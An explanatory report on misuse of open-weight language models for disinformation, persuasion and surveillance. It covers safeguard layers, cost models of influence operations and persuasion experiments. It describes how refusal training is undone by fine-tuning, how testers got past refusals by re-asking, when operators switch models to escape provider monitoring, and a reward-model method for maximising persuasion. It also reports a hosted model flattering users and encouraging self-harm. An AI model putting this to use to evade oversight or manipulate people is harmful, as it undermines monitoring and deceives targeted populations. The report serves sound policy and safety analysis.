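# Open-weight language models in disinformation, persuasion and surveillance, and whether safeguards last after release

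## Open-weight models, their safeguards and what release changes

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system that anyone can download, run privately, inspect and change. By contrast, people can use ChatGPT or Claude only through a company's own service, where the company can monitor them and block their access. The strongest open-weight models now trail those services by months, so propagandists, political campaigners and security agencies can use capable models that no company supervises. Research on how much the models help with such work is uneven. Another question is whether the safeguards that developers build into a model keep working once other people have a copy.

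### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that function. Training adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who copies those files has a copy of the model.

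*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a range of release, from models no outsider can access to models anyone may download under one licence or another. It defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Open-source release requires more, including an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies that account. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together. The distinction between open-weight and open-source hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more to outside researchers, who cannot easily check what a developer left out of the training data without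 seeing the data.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets their programs send text to the model and receive text back. Companies host open-weight models this way too. Someone who uses the Chinese model Kimi through its developer's app is using a hosted service, but they could also download the model and run it elsewhere.

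Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Larger models are harder to self-host. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good gaming graphics card, so running it takes a cluster of data-centre chips. Models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and models over 100 billion for just 1%, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But small models improve quickly. In August 2025, the research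 institute Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less, as listed in its *Open-weight models*.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It uses the same steps as the original training (show an example, compare the model's output with it, adjust the weights slightly) but needs a tiny fraction of the data and computing. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. A hospital might use it to teach a model the format of its discharge letters. Someone else might use it to remove behaviour that the developer trained into the model. This is one form of tampering, which means altering a model's weights or internal workings so that it no longer behaves as its developer intended.

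### The ordinary tasks beneath the misuse

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Producing it often involves rewriting, such as turning one invented story into a dozen versions that read as if different people wrote them, and marketing departments ask for the same kind of rewriting with true stories.

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target population thinks or does. It may rely on disinformation, but much of its material can be accurate, and often the main deception is about who is speaking. A typical task is translating a comment into the informal language used in a particular country.

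Persuasion means changing what people believe or intend to do through reasons, stories or appeals. It is legal and common, and the underlying task is arguing for one side. Experimenters commonly measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and they report the change in percentage points.

Surveillance means systematically gathering and analysing information about people to watch, profile or control them. The model's task here is to summarise several hundred posts by one person into a paragraph on that person's opinions and habits. Companies summarise customer reviews in much the same way.

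These tasks are harder to recognize from a single request than the misuse that dominates most discussion of AI safeguards. Unlike a request for a nerve agent recipe, a request to make a paragraph sound like a retired teacher from Leeds doesn't reveal harmful intent, and a model that refused every such request would be useless for writing. The intent tends to appear only in a pattern of requests, such as forty accounts asking for the same story in forty voices in one night, and only someone who can see the traffic can notice that pattern.

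### Three layers of safeguard

Developers apply safeguards at three levels: the weights, the software around the model, and the user. Safeguards in the weights include refusal training and data filtering. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, typically by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. Around the model, separate programs screen what users send and what the model returns, and developers monitor the logs for signs of abuse. Developers restrict users through accounts, identity checks, terms of use and bans.

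*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is the main technical survey of the subject. The table applies its account to the three layers.

| Layer | Safeguard | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | Refusal training | Comes with the files; the new holder can undo it |
| Inside the weights | Filtered training data | Comes with the files; harder to undo for some technical knowledge, little use against general habits such as toxicity |
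| Around the model | Input and output filters | Work only if the new holder chooses to run them |
| Around the model | Monitoring | Ends for self-hosted copies |
| On the user | Accounts, identity checks, bans | End for self-hosted copies |
| On the user | Terms of use | Remain as licence terms, but the developer cannot enforce them by cutting off access |

The two outer layers depend on the developer controlling access, and releasing the weights ends that control. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters and bans, but they apply only to its own customers.

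The inner layer is weaker than it may look in tests on an unmodified model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing unit within NIST, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. It also warned that users who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. Sometimes users don't need to tamper with the model at all. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Researchers also study tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard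 keeps working after tampering, but Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Casper and colleagues read the evidence on filtering training data as favourable when developers remove an entire scientific domain, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but unfavourable when they target simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They also point out that a model lacking knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when experimenters supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

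Filtering dangerous material out of training data can have only a modest effect when the dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro before its open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore lowered the score by about ten points, while the rest of the new training raised it by far more.

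Filtering training data seems even less promising against disinformation, persuasion and surveillance. No separate body of text teaches a model to rewrite, argue or summarise, and no developer would want to remove those skills. Refusal training can make a model turn down a request that states a harmful purpose, but the user can leave the purpose out. The safeguards best suited to these misuses are probably the ones that run outside the model and can check many requests from the same customer, but they are not included when someone downloads the weights.

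### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In their survey, Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month when the survey appeared. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked websites to take down the old one, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

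In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages between February and November, smallest version first, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within about a week the files were circulating publicly. Meta released the successor openly that July, and many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount.

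Staged release is still the main way to learn how a model is used before publishing its weights, which can't be undone. A developer can first offer the model through its own service, watch for unexpected uses and strengthen the safeguards. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available in its apps on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days all use went through a service somebody could monitor. Problems discovered after the weights are out have to be handled through downstream mitigation, meaning any measure that tries to limit misuse once others have the weights, such as licence terms or the detection of machine-written text.

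Release also makes a model's use harder to track. Self-hosted models send no usage data to anyone, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. Researchers instead count downloads and published derivatives, but these figures do not show what people do with a model. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, whose provider can check its logs.

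### Who releases the strongest models, and how far behind they are

Chinese open language models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have widened their lead since, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open models. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The leading American model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026.

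Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by four months on average since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds the first day a public proprietary model reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, this method put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind.

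Other methods give longer gaps. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. A natural explanation is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on the public questions or similar material. Four months is a reasonable central figure, though it may understate the gap.

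AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using a new capability before it becomes available without safeguards. Its own figure for hacking skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions against applying that result to other abilities, and the caution applies here. A model four months behind on a general index may not be four months behind at writing a plausible local news story, a task that may not need a frontier model.

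### The benefits claimed for open release

The case for publishing weights rests on the same properties that worry its critics. AISI lists private use with no data going back to the provider, adaptation to special tasks, and a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. The last of these benefits exists because a release cannot be reversed. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds lower cost and the ability to audit a model. Mozilla gives examples of users whom a commercial provider might never have served, including a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

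Releasing weights also helps safety research, because studying a model's internal workings requires access to them. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. They also count the decentralisation of power as a benefit. That argument has some force when the alternative is a handful of companies deciding who may use the technology.

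Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both are talking about hacking, where defenders can patch the flaw, but there is no equally simple fix for a population targeted by an influence operation.

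Much of the policy debate is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Propagandists paid writers before they had language models, and they can also open accounts with hosted services. An open-weight model adds to the danger only to the extent that it does the work more cheaply or better than these alternatives, or removes the risk of losing an account.

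## Cost models: when an operator would choose an open model

Whether an open-weight model saves a propagandist money depends on what the same work costs by other means. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates these costs for one task, writing short social media posts in bulk. Influence operations don't publish their finances, so Musser took wages and quotas from news reports and job advertisements. Nearly all of these concerned Russian operations such as the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake accounts. The results are rough, but they show which costs matter.

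### Musser's cost model

An operator who needs a number of posts, n, can pay people to write them, use a hosted model whose provider looks for misuse and bans offenders, or self-host an open model. With either kind of model, staff review the drafts and post only the usable ones. Musser estimated these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
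| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster reviewing is than writing | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | Cost of running the model, per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| P | Cost of getting around one ban | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | $6.84 |

Three more inputs vary with the scenario. The usable share, p, is the fraction of drafts good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit. The detection rate, λ, is the chance that any one draft gets the operator banned. FC is the one-off cost of setting up a self-hosted model. The expected totals are:

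- People: n × w/L
- Hosted model: n/p × (w/(αL) + IC + λP)
- Self-hosted model: n/p × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

Dividing by p, the share of drafts that are usable, accounts for the discarded drafts, which staff still have to read and which give a provider more chances to notice the misuse. Running a model costs little compared with wages, so using one is cheaper than paying human writers roughly when α, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, is greater than 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the operator breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

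Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. On average, a model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). At 75% usable, a campaign of ten million posts saved about $3 million (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Campaigns of that size are realistic for some states. Musser estimated from Twitter's published takedown data that the accounts linked to Serbia, to Saudi Arabia and to Turkey had posted more than ten million tweets per country.

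Monitoring a hosted model can wipe out this saving if the operator's only alternative is to hire writers. With 75% of drafts usable, the provider would have to catch about 4% of them to make the operator give up on the model. An open substitute changes the calculation, because the operator will stay with the hosted model only while

λP < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

where p₁ is the hosted model's usable share and p₂ the open model's. In words, the expected cost of bans has to be smaller than the reviewing time saved by the better model. If the open model does 90% as well and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, Musser found that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a ten-million-post campaign. A detection rate of about 0.2% per draft is enough to make the operator switch, and catching more after that achieves nothing.

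The paper's headline results give a higher figure, $740,000, for usable shares of 75% and 70%, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Musser's midpoints give about $67,000. Even the most extreme inputs give about $930,000, far below the $3 million at the top of the paper's interval, so the lower estimate is safer to use.

### A batch of 100,000 posts

The totals below are illustrative. They are calculated from the formulas for a batch of 100,000 posts, using Musser's midpoints and $600 figure for downloading and fine-tuning an open model. The batch size, the $50 cost of a ban and the usable shares of 25%, 50% and 90% are example values.

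| Method | Usable share | Detection rate | Cost per ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | $36,500 |
| Hosted | 75% | 0.1% | $6.84 | $10,300 |
| Hosted | 75% | 1% | $6.84 | $18,600 |
| Hosted | 75% | 0.1% | $50 | $16,100 |
| Hosted | 50% | 0.1% | $6.84 | $15,500 |
| Self-hosted | 90% | – | – | $8,500 |
| Self-hosted | 70% | – | – | $10,700 |
| Self-hosted | 50% | – | – | $14,800 |
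| Self-hosted | 25% | – | – | $28,900 |

If 75% of the hosted model's drafts are usable, the operator has to generate about 133,000 drafts to get 100,000 posts. A detection rate of 0.1% would lead to 133 bans, which cost about $900 in staff time. The hosted model is about $400 cheaper under these assumptions than an open model with a 70% usable share, so the operator has little reason to prefer either. The open model becomes cheaper if the provider detects more than about 0.14% of drafts, or if each ban costs more than about $9.60.

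The number of posts also matters, because the set-up cost is the same for ten posts as for a million. Musser estimated that self-hosting pays off above roughly 130,000 posts if 85% of each model's output is usable and the detection rate is 0.1%. Smaller campaigns would do better to accept the bans. Training a model from scratch would cost $4.6 million and pay off only above about 410 million posts, so even governments have little economic reason to do it when they can download one.

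### What has changed since 2023

Running costs have fallen a lot, but this has a limited effect on the total cost because most of the money goes on reviewers. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that generating text with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs about one-fifteenth of what it did with GPT-4 in early 2023. Even if running the open model cost nothing, the $10,700 batch would still cost $9,300.

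Cheaper hardware lets more people self-host. Puri looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated several kinds of campaign, including disinformation, using models under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates of the workload. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for such campaigns.

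The usable share has probably changed in favour of open models, which now trail hosted ones by about four months. When the two are equally good, the right-hand side of the switching condition is zero, and the set-up cost is an operator's only reason to stay on a monitored service. Refusals can lower a hosted model's usable share further. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 17 models from eight providers on content for influence operations, found that many of the safer models avoided political writing. Someone with a model's weights can try to remove this behaviour through training.

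Removing the human reviewers would change the costs most. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), a study of small open models, concludes that fully automated production is within reach. If an operator posted every draft unread, the illustrative batch would cost about $1,600 on a self-hosted model and $1,700 on a hosted one with a 0.1% detection rate. At a 1% detection rate, the hosted batch would cost $7,800, and bans would be the main expense unless the operator also automated opening new accounts.

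Part of the price of a new fake account is the phone verification it needs. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) tracks the market for these verifications. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. If accounts with AI providers cost about as much to verify, an operator who is banned loses mainly staff time. Providers could make banned accounts more expensive to replace by asking for identity documents, but this would also push more operators towards open models.

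Operators don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser points to Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message by mistake, a sign that their owners had chosen a hosted tool for convenience. In *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, a summary of the work for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Musser expects operators to try hosted models first and suggests that a detection rate of about 1% may be enough to make them switch to open models. At least one operator, the Russian network CopyCop, has since turned to self-hosted open models.

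### The marginal-risk framework

Assessing marginal risk requires more than estimating how much an operator saves on writing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for such an assessment, which apply to disinformation roughly as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including who is behind it and with what resources. Musser's case is an organisation with paid staff that posts in bulk. A lone activist has no payroll to cut, so the savings would look different.
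2. Establish the existing risk without open models. States were already posting millions of messages before language models were any good, though nobody knows how many minds they changed.
3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms look for accounts that behave alike or are linked to each other, and they demand phone verification. Those checks work on human and machine writing alike.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The answer depends on the baseline. In the first comparison above, the self-hosted model saves about $26,000 against human writers and nothing against a lightly monitored hosted model. Most of the saving therefore comes from language models in general, while open release limits how much monitoring can take back.
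5. Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk. Platforms can improve their behavioural checks, but a model's developer cannot ban someone who is self-hosting.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The largest one here is whether extra posts reach anybody.

Kapoor and colleagues scored Musser's paper against these steps. They gave it full marks for identifying the threat and stating its assumptions, but found no analysis of how well existing defences work. They also judged that it lacked evidence of marginal risk, because it showed that content gets cheaper but not that anyone wants more of it or that it works. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined had gaps. In their view, these gaps left the risk unproven but did not make the studies wrong.

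According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models. It adds that a comparison made on release day isn't enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. Kapoor and colleagues' framework leaves out the benefits of release, so a finding of some marginal risk isn't by itself a reason to withhold a model.

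### Whether writing is the bottleneck

Musser estimated only the cost of writing and acknowledged that running a network of fake accounts may cost more. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably matters more than writing. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, go further and argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown.

They argue that demand limits how much false news people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them. Most of the consumption comes from a small group who seek them out, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. More supply would matter only if these people couldn't find enough, and there is no sign of that. Attention is also limited, so a new post mostly competes with posts that already go unread.

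They make a similar point about quality. Better tools help journalists too, and reliable news is far more common than misinformation. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. They admit that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and may not hold elsewhere.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, revisited the question after the 2024 elections and found that the predicted large effects had not appeared. They accept that AI content could matter more in "data voids" (subjects or places where little other information circulates), but see no clear reason why it would do better there than other content.

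Prices for fake comments give the sceptics some support. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 200 fake comments, or five cents each. That is less than a post costs at Musser's midpoints, whether written by a human (36 cents) or drafted by a machine (about ten cents). The purchased comments may have been cruder than the posts Musser had in mind, but operators buying the cheapest comments had little left to save.

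Getting voters' attention costs far more than generating text. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that changing one voter's mind costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. They also found that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. In their second experiment, the chatbot typically wrote about 280 words per conversation, which costs a few cents, so nearly all the money goes on getting voters to talk to it. They used hosted Claude models, and a free model could save only those few cents per conversation.

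The objection is strong against the idea that cheap text alone will swing elections, but weaker against the narrower claim that cheap text also makes distribution cheaper. Musser notes that investigators have often caught influence operations by finding identical text across many accounts or clumsy translation. A model that writes fluently and words every post differently removes both clues. If the accounts then stay up longer, the operator has fewer to replace and more time to build an audience.

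*InfoOps Bench* describes current models as able to produce ready-to-post content in dozens of languages at marginal cost, where an operator once needed writers for each. An operator could therefore target small countries that were never worth hiring a team of translators for. Some of these countries may have the thin information supply that Simon and Altay treat as a possible exception. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* found that invented personas kept a stable style across contexts, which would help an account stay in character for months but may also give detectors a pattern to look for.

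*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a theoretical reply to the point that better tools help both sides. In its model, AI makes up a larger share of the cost of low-quality content than of high-quality content, so a fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by a larger percentage. This suggests that the volume of bad content could grow faster than that of good content. It does not bear directly on the threshold of 20 to 100, which concerns how appealing content is.

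Both sides expect more machine-written propaganda, so counting posts won't show which is right. If the sceptics are right, few people will see the extra posts beyond the small group already looking for such material, and operators will keep spending money on accounts, advertising and well-known voices. If their critics are right, operations will appear in more languages with smaller staffs, investigators will find less duplicated text, and fake accounts will last longer before platforms remove them. The most useful evidence would be how long fake accounts survive and how many real people see their posts.

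## Randomised experiments on persuasion by open models

Randomised experiments measure persuasion by having some human participants talk to a model that tries to persuade them, then comparing their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. The most extensive evidence on open-weight models comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The largest open model they tested moved opinions about as far as GPT-4o, a leading hosted model at the time. A much smaller open model did the same after the researchers added a second model to choose its replies.

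### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. They recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a University of Oxford press release, counts these responses as nearly 77,000 participants.

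Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with three statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. In the treatment group, a model then argued for a position the researchers had set in advance, whether or not the participant already agreed with it. The conversation lasted between two and ten turns, and the participant then rated the same statements again. Participants received the same fee even if they stopped after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

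The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's, adjusting for participants' starting opinions. They compared the groups, rather than relying only on how far each person moved, because people sometimes change an answer simply from having to give it twice. If the two averages were 69 and 60, the effect would be nine percentage points. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

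The average effect was 9.4 points across all conditions and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position.

### Open and hosted models compared

The first experiment included open models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and Meta's Llama 3 family. Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of them the same final training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to make the effect of model size easier to see. The table shows selected results, with each open model's parameter count in billions (B).

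| Model | Final training by | Effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Researchers | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | Researchers | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Llama 8B | Researchers | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Researchers | 6.3 | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Alibaba | 8.7 | 7.6 to 9.8 |
| Llama 405B | Researchers | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (hosted) | OpenAI | 8.4 | 7.9 to 8.9 |

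Llama 405B matched GPT-4o without special training in persuasion, while the smallest Qwen model had hardly any effect. The researchers measured size by compute, the total amount of calculation in a model's main training. Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was slightly larger, 1.83 points, among open models given identical final training, but size made no reliable difference among models with their developers' own final training.

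The final training seems to matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The researchers' trend line predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundred times the compute. The two Qwen1.5 72B entries in the table differ only in their final training, and their persuasiveness differs by 2.4 points. Hardly anyone can afford to train a model with ten times the compute, but many people can retrain one they have downloaded. If the final training does matter more, a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it could become after release.

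An earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), also found that gains in persuasiveness shrank as models got larger. It compared 24 models, and the most advanced were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that larger models have more of an advantage in conversation than in a single message.

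All these open models are now old. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Before their main experiment, they randomly assigned 1,000 people to a single conversation, either about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions) or about something unrelated. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and the hosted Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary within a group. Both effects are large by the standards of political persuasion, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the exact gap between the models is uncertain.

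Operators don't need open models to avoid refusals when generating ordinary political arguments. In the first of two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, hosted models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were assigned sides on immigration and the minimum wage, and argued them in every conversation. The main attractions of open weights for this use are therefore privacy from the provider and the freedom to retrain the model.

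### What made the models persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible, and it produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.60 points. Storytelling was no better than the simplest instruction. Two techniques that campaigners regard well did worse: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case.

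The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to have larger effects, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

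The advantage of the fact-based instruction may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le reused the wording in their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped three of the four models slightly, but with GPT-4.1 the increase in the share of participants taking the chatbot's side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

Personal information made little difference to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. They also trained models on data that included age, gender, party and other details, and used the same data to select replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. This is somewhat reassuring about microtargeting, the practice of tailoring political messages to individuals, although an effect this small might still be useful to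 an operator reaching millions of people.

Conversation worked better than a written message, at least at first. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Smaller studies have had different results. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations did better than a single basic argument.

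A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but the advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared. In the supplement to Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, the effect of conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points among participants who answered both surveys, while the effect of the written message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The later estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an operator who wants lasting change may gain little by replacing posts with chatbots.

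That follow-up covered only GPT-4o. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that ran on either DeepSeek or Claude. When the researchers told the chatbot to present social media favourably, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

These effects look smaller when compared with those of human persuaders. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which used older models, messages written by the models moved support by about two to four points, roughly as much as messages written by ordinary people. Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots increased support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots' advantage over the video was therefore about seven points, some of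 which may reflect the extra time people spent in conversation.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Someone with a model's weights can try to train it for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues first fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added an average of 0.26 points to their persuasive effect, which could easily be due to chance.

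A second method worked much better. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores text instead of writing it, on 56,283 conversations with known changes in the participant's opinion. It learned to predict the eventual change from an unfinished conversation. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Used alone, this method doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies.

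| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (pp) | Llama 3.1 405B (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 points in the same experiment. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, matched it. The researchers believe that better versions of the method could be more persuasive, because theirs chose only between replies to the same instruction and not, for example, between a story and a list of facts.

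Hosted models gained much less from this method, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hosted models' replies were more consistent. Choosing the best of several replies helps only if the replies differ in persuasiveness. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 only 1.9. A reward model that sometimes picks wrongly achieves only part of that gain.

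The method also limits what the Llama result shows about open models. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so an operator who copied this set-up would still depend on a hosted service and risk a ban. The operator would also have to collect the training data. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations amount to more than 8,000 hours of participants' time, and each person's opinion would have to be measured before and after.

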